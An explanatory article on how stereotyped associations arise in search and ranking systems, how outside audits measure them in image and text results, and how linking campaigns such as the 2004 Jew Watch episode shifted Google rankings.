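# How stereotyped associations enter search and ranking systems, and what remains after they are corrected

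## How search and ranking systems choose results for identity terms

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble recorded that a Google search for "black girls" in September 2011 returned a first page full of pornography, although the query contained no sexual word. An identity term is a word or phrase in a query that names a social group, such as "black girls" or "lesbienne" (French for "lesbian"), or a role that people strongly associate with one, such as "nurse". A search engine treats these terms much like any other words. Software chooses the results without an editor, by finding pages that might answer the query, scoring each one and sorting them by score. Systems that rank job candidates, products or stock photographs work in broadly the same way.

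Most of what the public knows about how large search engines work internally concerns Google, because the US government and a group of states brought an antitrust case against the company that put internal documents and notes of calls with its engineers on the record. The details below therefore come from one firm and mostly describe its systems in early 2025, when Google was already rethinking them around large language models.

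### From query to ranked list

Before anyone types a query, programs called crawlers fetch pages and follow the links on them to find more. Software then indexes the pages. According to Google's guide to how Search works, it analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group and stores the resulting information in a very large database called the index. Many pages are never indexed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), ruling on remedies in the antitrust case, found that Google scores the pages it crawls and tries to keep out those without value to users, such as spam-heavy or pornographic ones. A page missing from the index will rarely appear in results, whatever the query.

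A search engine first interprets the query. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes Nayak's demonstration of this step with the query "james allan umass". The software rewrote "umass" as "University of Massachusetts" and allowed for the spelling "Allen". The engine then retrieves candidates from its index, which at Google means narrowing millions of possible matches to tens of thousands. Later stages can promote only these candidates, so if retrieval finds few neutral pages for an identity term, careful scoring cannot add more.

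Google then scores the pages using more than 100 raw ranking signals, which are measured inputs to a page's score. Software combines these into a smaller number of top-level signals, then combines those into a single score for each page. Nayak opened an internal debugging window that listed the ten results for the query, with each page's total score and its score on every top-level signal. The court compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid of other signals. A correction to a lower-level signal therefore changes every signal built on it, but if only a top-level signal is corrected, the signals beneath it stay the same and other signals can still draw on them.

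After scoring pages, a search engine may re-rank them, which means reordering the list without changing the model that scored them. Google calls its re-ranking components "Twiddlers". Some ranking rules can only be applied to a list as a whole. For example, Google's guide to its ranking systems describes a rule that generally stops a single site from taking more than two of the top places.

In the last stage, the search engine displays a page that mixes ordinary links with advertisements, rows of images, fact panels and, since 2024, summaries that a language model writes from the results. These features have their own rankings, as the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim explained in a call recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). A search for an identity term can therefore return an unremarkable list of links beside a row of stereotyped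 pictures.

### Four kinds of ranking signal

Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* includes an internal Google slide, "The 3 Pillars of Ranking", which lists the pillars as the body of a page, the anchors that point to it and users' interactions with it. Machine learning has since added a fourth kind of signal, similarity of meaning. A stereotype can enter through any of the four.

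The oldest kind of ranking signal is the match between the words in a query and the words on a page. Google's traditional approach resembled a formula called BM25, which favours pages that use the query's words often, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for page length. Because this signal depends on what the page's author wrote, an author who wants visitors from a certain query can add its words to the page.

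Links record the choices of people who run other sites. A search engine can read a link's anchor text, the clickable words, as a description of the page it points to. Google also uses links to estimate a page's general quality, through PageRank among other signals. Kim described that estimate as largely the same from one query to the next, so a page with a high estimate benefits from it in every query for which it is a candidate, including those that contain an identity term.

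Google's main click signal, Navboost, is essentially a large table of how often users clicked each page for each query over the most recent 13 months, with separate counts by location and device type. Kim also mentioned the time a user spends on a page before returning to the results. Users can choose only from the results the engine shows them. Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it. It favoured links already near the top, so using it would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer then devised a version that accounted for position.

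Search systems can compare meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, texts or images. Items used in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. Google's RankEmbed model turns the query and the page into one embedding each and measures how close they are, so a page can score well without containing the words of the query. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google trained RankEmbed on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on quality scores from human raters. Its similarity scores therefore partly reflect users' past clicks.

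The four kinds also differ in how easily an engineer can repair them. Kim said that people had crafted almost all of Google's signals by hand, setting curves and thresholds, so they know what to fix when something breaks. Kim named two exceptions, the machine-learning systems RankBrain and DeepRank. Signals of that type may have no single threshold to adjust.

### What counts as a stereotyped association

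A stereotyped association is a learned link between an identity term and results that repeat a stereotype the user did not ask for. The link comes from the system's signals rather than from a rule someone at the company wrote. Results for "stereotypes about nurses" do not count, because the user asked for stereotypes.

Many offensive results fall outside this definition. Nayak cited reports that Google had returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur". The result was false and offensive, and Holocaust denial is a common form of antisemitism, but the query names an event, and the problem was that Google ranked an unreliable page above reliable ones. Google responded by ranking reliable results first. That would do little against stereotypes that come from reliable pages. A stock-photo site with accurate captions is reliable, but if all its pictures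 of chief executives show men, a search engine will still learn from it to associate "CEO" with men.

Search results can be lopsided without being stereotyped. If 85 percent of the nurses in a country are women, image results for "nurse" in which 85 percent of the people are women reflect the occupation, while results with 98 percent exaggerate the imbalance. This judgement depends on the baseline, which is the distribution the results are compared with. Someone who thinks the baseline should be an equal split will object to both sets of results. Results with the right share of women can still stereotype them, for example by showing the women in party costumes and the men in hospital scrubs.

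### An example with four signals

A hypothetical search engine uses one signal of each kind. Each signal ranges from 0 to 1 and counts for a quarter of the total score. Two pages, one neutral and one that repeats a stereotype, are candidates for the top result for an identity term.

| Page | Words | Links | Clicks | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral page | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
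| Stereotyped page, before any correction | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stereotyped page, link signal cut | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Stereotyped page, link and click signals cut | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The neutral page matches the words of the query better but scores lower on every other signal. An engineer discovers that a cluster of related sites has been linking to the stereotyped page with the identity term as anchor text, and cuts that page's link signal from 0.9 to 0.4, the same as the neutral page's. This is a targeted correction, a change meant to remove one known association. It works as intended, yet the stereotyped page still comes first, at 0.60 against 0.55. The remaining effect comes from a residual association, a stereotyped association that still affects results after a targeted correction. The page drops to second place, at 0.50, only when the engineer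 also cuts its click signal to 0.4.

Cutting only the stereotyped page's link signal would have put the neutral page first if the signal had fallen below 0.2, less than half the neutral page's own. This is because the stereotyped page's other three signals add up to 2.0, and the neutral page's four add up to 2.2. If only the click signal had been cut, it would have had to fall below 0.1. Nayak described Google's top-level signals as weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals. Adding logarithms in this example, again with equal weights, gives the same order at every step as simple averaging. Real engines use many more signals and weigh them unequally, so the example shows only that a correct repair can leave the ranking unchanged. Finding out how often that happens requires evidence.

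### How an association outlasts its correction

In the example, an association survives through another signal. This is more likely in a working engine than the separate columns suggest, because the signals influence one another. Discounting suspect clicks in a table like Navboost does not remove their effect on a model trained on the same search logs. The model will keep placing the page near the identity term at least until someone retrains it, and perhaps afterwards if the new logs include clicks on results from the old ranking.

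A different wording can bring the association back. After both cuts in the example, the neutral page leads by only 0.05, and most of its score comes from matching words. If a user searches with a synonym that doesn't appear on the page, its word signal might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. With everything else unchanged, its score would drop to 0.475 and the stereotyped page would rank first again. This assumes that the correction still applies to the new wording, which it would not if it were tied to one exact phrase. Correcting phrases one at a time is impractical because rare or unique queries make up a large share of all searches. Systems that match by meaning might help. Google describes RankBrain as able to return pages that lack the exact words of a query. A correction made inside such a system could spread to phrasings that nobody listed, but so could a mistake. Either would be spillover, a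 change, for better or worse, in associations that the correction did not target.

Correcting the results for one group may also leave those for another unchanged. In an excerpt from Noble's book that Time published in 2018, Noble describes 2013 searches for Asian, Indian, Latina and white girls that returned results sexualising girls, selling them or treating them as curiosities. The inclusion of white girls weakly suggests that part of the association came from the word "girls", which a correction to queries containing "black" would not address. Noble also maintained that the results were more explicit for women of colour, which would mean that the race term had an effect of its own.

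Finally, the association can persist in another product that uses the same data or model. Google's FastSearch, which relies on RankEmbed signals, supplies language models with web results on which to base their answers. The Gemini app uses it, as do outside businesses through Google's cloud service Vertex AI. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than Search and does not produce Search's fully ranked results. A correction that re-ranks the finished list in Search might therefore not affect FastSearch, whereas a correction to RankEmbed itself should affect both. This follows from the architecture the court described, but the case was about competition, and nobody in it tested whether a stereotype had persisted this way.

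### What outsiders can see

Nayak's debugging window would settle many arguments about why a page ranks where it does, but almost nobody outside Google has access to anything like it. The published notes of both calls contain redactions. Kim remarked that even the leaked Google documents that named parts of the ranking system did not give the curves and thresholds. The court declined to make Google give competitors its popularity and quality signals. A talk for Google employees, released as a trial exhibit, advised them to discuss social fairness in results "with great caution" and to mention the use of clicks in search only to people who needed to know.

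Researchers therefore usually infer the cause of a result from the outside, and more than one cause tends to fit. A common explanation for sexualised results is that they merely reflect what most people search for. In *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, an interview with Chamberlain, Noble agreed that engines retrieve popular sites but pointed out that they also retrieve sites whose owners have used money and skill to reach the first page. Both explanations predict the same page of results, although the cause is mainly clicks in the first and at least partly words and links arranged by site owners in Noble's.

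The invented engine has the same problem. An outsider who checked it before and after the engineer cut the link signal would have found the stereotyped page on top both times, and might reasonably have concluded that no one had changed the engine. If the order had changed, the outsider could not have told whether the engineer had cut two signals moderately, cut one severely, or added a re-ranking rule for that query. Those repairs would have quite different effects on queries that were worded differently or were about other groups.

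## Measuring a stereotyped association in ranked results

Researchers who cannot see a system's ranking signals can still measure its results with an audit, a systematic test from outside in which they send queries and record what comes back. They choose queries, including some for comparison, keep the location and account constant, collect the top results, label who or what they show, choose a baseline and compute a score. Gender in image results for occupations suits this method well because people can label what the images show and governments publish statistics on who does each job.

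### From queries to labelled results

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, used a method that later work followed. They started from the occupations in US labour statistics and removed those with no obvious search term or with gendered names, such as "seamstress", which left 96. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each occupation. They paid three people per image to record whether it showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender, and kept the majority label. They then dropped occupations with too many disputed labels, too many images of mixed groups or too few people, such as "dishwasher", which mostly returned pictures of machines. This left 45 occupations.

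Comparing queries that differ by a word or phrase can show how that wording affects the results. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) searched for "person" and "intelligent person", as well as "woman", "intelligent woman" and their male equivalents. If "intelligent person" returns a larger share of men than "person" does, the adjective is responsible for the increase. Occupation queries can be varied in a similar way. When Feng and Shah added "United States" to "CEO" in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed*, the images included fewer women, according to the University of Washington.

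Results also vary with place, time and search history. Ulloa's team queried four search engines from three locations, with two browsers, in two waves. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues ran each search from a fresh Google account on servers in New York, then repeated the collection from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto. Fresh accounts make the results comparable, but someone with years of search history may see different results.

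The auditor must also decide how many results to collect, usually called k. A percentage taken over 100 images is stable, but it doesn't show who appears at the top, where most people look. In a Pew Research Center study of more than 100 occupations, reported by Valley News, the first picture of a man was generally the second image on the page, while the first picture of a woman was often the fourth.

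### Choosing a baseline

Langston (2015) reported that women made up 11 percent of the people in image results for "CEO" in Kay's 2013 searches, compared with 27 percent of US chief executives. Raising the share to 27 percent would have matched the real-world baseline but left women 23 percentage points short of an equal split.

The argument for real-world shares is that they separate what the search engine adds from what the labour market already contains. Results that match them also give users an accurate picture of the profession. Kay and colleagues expected that matching these shares would require only small changes to most results and would hardly affect how users judged their quality. But the auditor has to pick a country and a year, and many identity terms have no official statistics. For example, no census counts intelligent people by gender. Where discrimination has kept women out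 of a job, results that match the workforce also reproduce the effects of that discrimination.

The argument for equal shares is that someone who types "nurse" has not specified a gender, so the engine has no reason to favour one. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) took this view in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral* and scored image search models by the normalised difference between the numbers of male and female images they retrieved. Kay's team thought balanced results might weaken people's stereotypes about who does which job over years, but users might like the results less in the short run. Participants in one of the team's experiments gave higher ratings to results that matched an occupation's stereotype. A balanced page would also misrepresent the present workforce.

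The choice of baseline is partly political, and Kay's team declined to make it. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), whose method LinkedIn uses to rank job candidates, also leaves the desired distribution open. It could come from a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. An auditor who publishes the raw shares lets readers apply either baseline. Real-world shares, where they exist, are the better baseline for the narrower question of whether an engine exaggerates a stereotype.

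### Scoring a ranked list

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two distributions as a single number. Each group's baseline share is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the baseline share divided by the share in the results, and the products are added up. If the baseline is 30 percent women and the top ten results show one woman and nine men, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. It would be zero if the results matched the baseline.

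If no women appear, the first term becomes 0.3 ln(0.3/0), which is infinite. Analysts avoid this by smoothing, or adding a small imaginary amount of each group to the results. Adding one extra result, split 30 to 70 like the baseline, gives women a share of 2.7 percent and the list a score of about 0.49. Adding a tenth of a result, split the same way, gives a score of about 1.14. Because the score of a list without women depends heavily on the amount of smoothing, two such scores are comparable only if the analyst smoothed both lists the same way.

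The KL divergence also changes if the two distributions are swapped. Geyik and colleagues weighted by the shares in the results, which gives 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.116. In this version, a list with no women scores ln(1/0.7), about 0.357, and needs no smoothing. This helps when scoring a list at every depth, because a list of one result always lacks one gender, which would make the first version infinite.

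Geyik's team computed the divergence for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, then took a weighted average. The weight at each depth is 1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the depth plus one, so the first depth counts fully and the tenth counts 0.29. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) traces this approach to Yang and Stoyanovich, who wanted a measure that gave more importance to the top of the list. With the baseline at 30 percent, here is how the average changes with the position of the only woman in the top ten:

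| Position of the only woman | Divergence at depth ten | Weighted average over depths one to ten |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.116 | 0.31 |
| Fourth | 0.116 | 0.20 |
| Tenth | 0.116 | 0.34 |

By this average, tenth place is worse than fourth, a difference that a count of the top ten would not show. First place is also worse than fourth, because a list that consists of one woman is far above the 30 percent baseline. Geyik's team acknowledged that the measure cannot distinguish too many women from too few. They paired it with a simpler one, skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share in the results to its desired share. Here skew at depth ten is −1.10 for women and 0.25 for men, and the negative value means that women are underrepresented.

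The average also cannot reach zero in this example. As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains, a zero would require a match at every depth, and a single top result cannot be 30 percent female. A score is therefore easier to interpret next to the best score any ordering could achieve. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. The midpoint gives a nonzero share to every group that appears in either distribution, so the result is always finite.

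### Exaggeration in image results

Kay's team fitted a statistical model across their 45 occupations instead of scoring each list. For an occupation with 50 percent women, the model predicted about 45 percent women in the images (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 48). They also found that the results exaggerated occupational stereotypes, so that jobs with many men appeared to have even more, though the evidence for this effect was weaker (p = 0.06). Both effects reduced the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones, leaving those images close to reality.

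The images differed in quality as well as number. The team had people rate the top images of each gender, and the raters found those that went against an occupation's stereotype less professional, less competent and more inappropriate. Many of the women in results for "construction worker" were sexualised caricatures. The team pointed out that the ratings might partly reflect the raters' own stereotypes. Either way, a score based on each gender's share of the images does not measure these differences.

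Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2020 on a much larger scale, using the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles. They scored each occupation or role from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match with US census data, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the census, or about 57.5 percent and 54 percent men. A comparable score from the text of Google News was zero. The images still overrepresented men, as they had in 2013, although the average gap was modest.

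The same research group later found an age distortion that counting men and women would not reveal. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on every platform, but US census data showed no clear age difference between working women and men. In a set of Google images of celebrities with known birth dates, the women were 5.35 years younger on average, so the gap did not depend on labellers misjudging women's ages. In sales occupations, women were older than men in every census year examined but younger in Google's images.

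### Effects on people

Biased results matter more if they change what people believe. Kay's team asked participants to estimate the share of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them image results with an altered gender balance and asked again. Participants mostly kept to their earlier estimates, but the images accounted for about 7 percent of the later estimates. At that rate, replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would raise an estimate by about seven percentage points, and raising women's share of the "CEO" images from 11 to 27 percent would raise it by about one. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect than this single viewing, as research on television suggests, but Kay's team did not test that.

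In the 2024 study, 423 people searched Google for occupations and uploaded what they found. One group uploaded images and another uploaded text from Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Afterwards the image group associated the occupations with one gender more strongly than the other two groups did, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text group did not differ from the control group. A test of unconscious associations also showed more bias in the image group than in the control group, but the difference between the image and text groups was not statistically significant. The study gives good evidence that pictures strengthen gender associations more than news text does. It did not compare stereotyped pictures with balanced ones, so it does not show how much a corrected ranking would help.

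The 2025 experiment tested associations between gender and age in 459 people. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age of its workers as 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with a control group that saw no occupational images, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after a man's. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so some of the 5.46-year gap may come from what they already believed. Kay's study isolates the effect of the ranking better because the researchers set the gender balance, and it found a small effect.

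### Measuring text results

For text results, the simplest measure is to count gendered words such as "she", "man" or "aunt" in each result, subtract the male count from the female count, and average the differences, giving higher-ranked results more weight. If the top three results for "nurse" have differences of 4, 0 and −2, the weights used above give (4 + 0 − 1) / 2.13, or an average of about 1.4 more female than male words per page. Dividing each count by the page's length keeps long pages from dominating.

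Such counts miss stereotypes that contain no gendered word. "The nurse is affectionate" never mentions a woman, yet it joins two ideas that people associate with women. Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, devised a measure for these cases, usually shortened to GSR. It uses embeddings to give every word a gender score:

1. Take ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", subtract one embedding from the other in each pair, and find the main direction the differences share. A word's position along this direction is its score. "Sister" gets 0.31 and "brother" −0.22.
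2. Average the scores of the words in the query, leaving out common words such as "the".
3. Do the same for each document, also leaving out any words from the query, so that repeating the query does not count as agreement.
4. Average the documents' scores with more weight on higher ranks.
5. Repeat for many queries, plot the score of each result list against the score of its query, and fit a straight line. GSR is the slope of the line.

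A positive slope means that queries associated with one gender tend to return text associated with the same gender. Fabris's team checked this on artificial search engines. An engine that answered job queries only with stereotyped sentences, such as "The plumber is hardworking", scored 0.16, one that returned every matching sentence scored 0, and one that returned only counter-stereotyped sentences scored −0.16.

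Real engines should not score zero, because a useful page about in vitro fertilisation will contain many words associated with women. The team therefore calculated a baseline from about 528,000 news documents and 249 queries for which human assessors had marked the relevant documents. An ideal engine that returned exactly those documents scored 0.085. The word-matching formula BM25 scored 0.094, and a system that averaged word embeddings scored 0.16. Two neural rankers (neural networks trained to rate how well a document answers a query) scored 0.090 and 0.11. These were laboratory systems searching a news archive. To apply the method to a live engine, outsiders would have to collect relevance judgements for its pages themselves.

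GSR also has limitations. It ignores word order, so "nurses are not all women" scores much like its opposite. It rated "child labor" as one of the most female queries, apparently because "labor" can also mean giving birth. And because GSR is a slope, it doesn't detect a slant that is the same for every query. An engine that returned equally male-dominated text for all 249 queries would score zero. A simple word count would detect that slant, so there is good reason to use both measures.

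The embeddings used for measurement can also share biases with the engine being tested. When Fabris and colleagues measured the system that averaged Word2Vec embeddings, it scored 84 percent above the ideal engine using Word2Vec but 62 percent above using FastText, a different set of embeddings. Both sets put the systems in nearly the same order, so the order of the engines is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

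### Errors in labels and benchmarks

Every score depends on the labels used to compute it. Suppose an automatic classifier mislabels 10 percent of women as men and 10 percent of men as women. Results with 10 percent women will appear to have 18 percent, because more men than women are mislabeled. If the baseline is 30 percent, the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Unequal error rates can also create a gap where none exists. If the classifier mislabels 15 percent of women but only 1 percent of men, results with exactly 30 percent women will appear to have about 26 percent. The baseline comes from a census, so it has no matching error to cancel this out.

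In the 2024 Google study, women's under-representation looked larger when a deep-learning classifier labelled the faces than when people did. Human labellers also make systematic mistakes. Only 64 percent of Kay's "firefighter" images had a majority label, largely because many showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male. In "hairdresser" images, the labellers could not easily tell the worker from the client. Kay's team decided against asking which person was the hairdresser, because the answer might itself rest on a stereotype, and dropped both occupations.

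A score may not measure a response to gender even when the labels are correct. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined four photograph collections used to test vision-language models, which process images and text together. They first trained classifiers to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from other information. Classifiers given a list of the objects in the picture were right 71 to 81 percent of the time, and those given the background with the person blacked out were right 58 to 66 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent.

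Researchers measured gender bias in image models before and after altering the photographs slightly, in ways that didn't make anyone's gender harder to recognise. For models that retrieve images, the score was the largest skew of either gender among the top 1,000 results, measured against equal shares. Lightly blurring the background changed one model's score on one collection by 43 percent, but most changes were smaller, often between 5 and 25 percent. In models that answer questions about images, the same blur changed some scores by more than 160 percent, although percentages like these can be large because the original score was small. The alterations also changed which models looked least biased.

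Hirota and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks often measure how models respond to objects and backgrounds instead of gender, and recommended publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes under such alterations. The distinction matters a great deal to an engineer, though less to someone looking at a page of results, who sees a row of men either way. Objects and backgrounds can act as proxies, features that carry information about group membership without naming the group. If a model ranks pictures of women highly for "nurse" because they contain hospital wards, changing how it represents women may barely change the ranking.

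## Tracing an association to links and descriptions on the web

An audit can show that an engine exaggerates a stereotype without showing which ranking signal is responsible. Links are easier to investigate from outside than most signals because anyone can look up many of the links to a page and read their wording, whereas the company keeps click records private.

### PageRank

PageRank estimates a page's importance from the links that point to it. Google's founders published the method in 1998, when their engine was a Stanford prototype covering about 24 million pages. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, imagined a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, its score is:

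PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

N is the number of pages on the web, and C(T1) is the number of links on page T1. A link therefore counts for more if it comes from an important page, and for less if that page has many other links. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − d, but they also wrote that the scores add up to one, which requires dividing that term by N.

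Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B, while B and C both link to A. The first term is 0.15/3, or 0.05, and this is C's whole score because no page links to it. The other two scores satisfy two equations: PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(B) + 0.05] and PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A). Solving them gives 0.486 for A and 0.464 for B. A search engine with millions of pages instead starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. In this example, A's score goes from 0.333 to 0.617, then to 0.376, and its distance from 0.486 shrinks by 15 percent each round.

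| Where C links | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A only | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.05 |
| To both A and B | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| To B only | 0.464 | 0.486 | 0.05 |

Moving C's one link from A to B reverses the order of A and B, although C is the least important page on this web. C might belong to the owner of the page it links to. Every page receives a little PageRank from the surfer's random jumps and passes most of it on, so a site owner can gain some PageRank by creating extra pages. On a web of millions of pages, each extra page adds very little. Brin and Page thought that letting the surfer jump only to one page or a chosen group of pages could make such manipulation nearly impossible. C would then have no PageRank to pass on unless it was one of the chosen pages.

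PageRank takes no account of words, so it cannot connect a page to a particular identity term.

### Anchor text

Anchor text, the words of a link, can make that connection. According to Brin and Page, most search engines of the time associated a link's words only with the page that contained it. Google also indexed them under the page the link pointed to. Brin and Page reasoned that other people often describe a page more accurately than its author does, and that anchor text makes it possible to find images and programs, which contain little or no text to index. Their prototype indexed more than 259 million anchors. Brin and Page warned that the prototype could return a page that had never existed, as long as links pointed to it.

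A page can therefore rank for words it does not contain. For years the top result for "click here" was Adobe's page for its Acrobat software, because so many sites had used those words to link to it, without any plan to affect its ranking. Coordinated linking to push a page up for a chosen phrase is called Google bombing. In the best-known case, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on the White House site until it became the top result for that phrase.

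Tatum (2005), in *Deconstructing Google bombs*, found 2,690 links to the biography, or about 1,000 after ignoring repeats from the same site. Government sites supplied 43 percent, and blogs and personal pages, most of them taking part in the campaign, supplied another 43 percent. The government links probably helped the bloggers by raising the biography's PageRank for every query, while the bloggers' links connected it to the phrase. A campaign for an uncommon phrase could be very small. In the summer of 2005, Tatum asked a class of undergraduates to promote a cause, and they got a library project to the top of the results for "issues that matter".

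### Jew Watch and the linking campaign

In March 2004 J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in Northern California, reported that Google's top result for "Jew", out of 1.72 million, was an antisemitic site called Jew Watch. The next two results were a "messianic Jewish" ministry and an online encyclopedia of Judaism. According to Snopes, a fact-checking site, Jew Watch had ranked first since 2001, apart from short interruptions.

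Google declined to intervene. Its spokesman, David Krane, said the company did not adjust rankings by hand and made exceptions only for illegal content. JTA's *Google flap shows Web challenge* reported that a petition to remove the site, started by New York real estate investor Steven Weinstock, had drawn more than 118,000 replies by late April. Krane answered that petitions had no effect on the ranking technology. However, *Joogle, Part 2* (dw, 2004) relayed a finding by Seth Finkelstein, who had investigated the ranking, that the site was missing from the French and German versions of Google.

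Google posted an explanation above the results, which is quoted in *"Jew" in Wikipedia*, a mailing-list discussion with the linguist Nunberg (2012). Google attributed the result to word usage, saying that people often use "Jew" in antisemitic contexts, while Jewish organisations more often write "Jewish". It added that searches for "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jewish people" returned informative results. If so, the stereotyped association was tied to one wording, and an auditor who had tested only "Jewish" would have missed it.

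Meanwhile Daniel Sieradski, who edited the blog Jewschool, asked other sites to link the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's article of that name. The article reached the first page of results within a week, but not the top, according to The Longest Now's *Feeling Lucky, Jew?* (2004). Bertram (2004) joined the campaign on 5 April with the post *Joogle*, which at first put the link on a phrase about the relevant Wikipedia entry. One reader pointed out that this would promote the article for the wrong phrase. Another replied that the wording did not matter, because any link would raise the article's PageRank and the article already contained the word "Jew". Any link could raise the article's PageRank, but a link on the word "Jew" also strengthened the article's match with the query.

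The campaign's effect was hard to track from outside Google. On 6 April one of Bertram's readers announced that Jew Watch had lost first place. A few hours later another said it was still first for anyone who had turned off SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results. A third noted that results varied slightly between Google's server farms.

By late April Wikipedia's article was first, and JTA reported that Jew Watch no longer appeared in results for "Jew". The new links explain Wikipedia's rise better than Jew Watch's disappearance, because they raised a competing page without lowering any of Jew Watch's own ranking signals. During the campaign, the company hosting Jew Watch had apparently shut it down for nearly a week, and several people told JTA that the outage had lowered its rank. The site later returned with help from a well-known neo-Nazi site.

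Jew Watch then returned to the results. *Web links and search engine ranking* (Bar-Ilan, 2006) reports that it and Wikipedia's article were the top two results in July 2004. By then Jew Watch's supporters were running a linking campaign too. A reader's comment from January 2007 put Wikipedia's article first and Jew Watch third. The users' campaign worked as a targeted correction in that it made a lasting change to the first result, but it left a residual association a place or two lower on the same page.

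Other linking campaigns had mixed results. Internet News' *Google PageRanks MLK Mistake* describes an attempt to push martinlutherking.org, a white supremacist site, from the top of the results for "Martin Luther King". A page on the Nobel Prize site overtook it, but martinlutherking.org regained first place before dropping to fifth by press time. Bar-Ilan's *Google bombing from a time perspective* (2007) revisited nine once-successful Google bombs that were 10 to 40 months old. Six of the promoted pages still held top positions, while the other three bombs no longer worked. How long a bomb lasted seemed to depend on whether its purpose was humour, ego or ideology, and on the community behind it.

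### Competing explanations for Jew Watch's rank

Google gave two compatible explanations. The one it posted above the results concerned word usage, while Krane had told J. Weekly that a site's rank depended on how many pages linked to it and how prominent those pages were. Many links from small sites could add up. If mainstream Jewish sites seldom used the singular noun, Jew Watch had fewer strong competitors for it, and links could then have decided the order of the remaining sites. Nunberg noted that Google also considered how prominently a word appeared on a site, for example in headings.

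Word usage does not fully explain the ranking. The ministry and the encyclopedia ranked second and third for the same word, so antisemitic sites were not the only ones using it, and some other signal may have put Jew Watch first. Haskell, in *Internet and Ignorance*, also thought vocabulary was only part of the problem and connected the ranking with a rise in anti-Jewish attitudes. The evidence is that the two roughly coincided. A change in attitudes could affect Google's ranking only through something the engine measured, such as new links, and Haskell did not trace any.

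Accounts disagree about which links put Jew Watch first. Snopes and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* attributed the rank to links from other sites. The case study added that Jew Watch had existed for years and that some people suspected its supporters of a Google bomb. Krane said he could not tell whether it was one. None of the three said how many links there were. Tatum found no indication that outside links had put Jew Watch first and attributed its position to links within the site. These could have contributed, since every internal link reading "Jew Watch" would have connected the home page with the query.

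Tatum's evidence on this point is thin. The study breaks down the 2,160 links to Wikipedia's article, 87 percent of which came from blogs and 10 percent from other Wikipedia pages, but not the links to Jew Watch. It also came out more than a year after the news coverage and the rival campaigns had changed the links to both pages. The lack of a visible outside campaign in that data is therefore weak evidence about which links existed in 2001.

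Bar-Ilan asked why people had linked to the two pages. Most of the links came from blogs and discussions, and extremely few expressed appreciation of either page's content. This undermines an assumption behind ranking by links, that people link to pages they value. A blogger who linked to Jew Watch to condemn it could have helped keep it near the top. In 2005 Google began promoting a "nofollow" tag that lets an author link to a page without giving it credit in the rankings, but this helps only if the page's critics use it. Bar-Ilan's study describes links from after the controversy began, so it is better evidence about why Jew Watch remained near the top than about how it got there.

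The most likely cause is a combination of unusual word usage and some kind of links. Nobody outside Google could say how much each contributed, but if most of the advantage came from the word itself, discounting suspicious links would have changed little.

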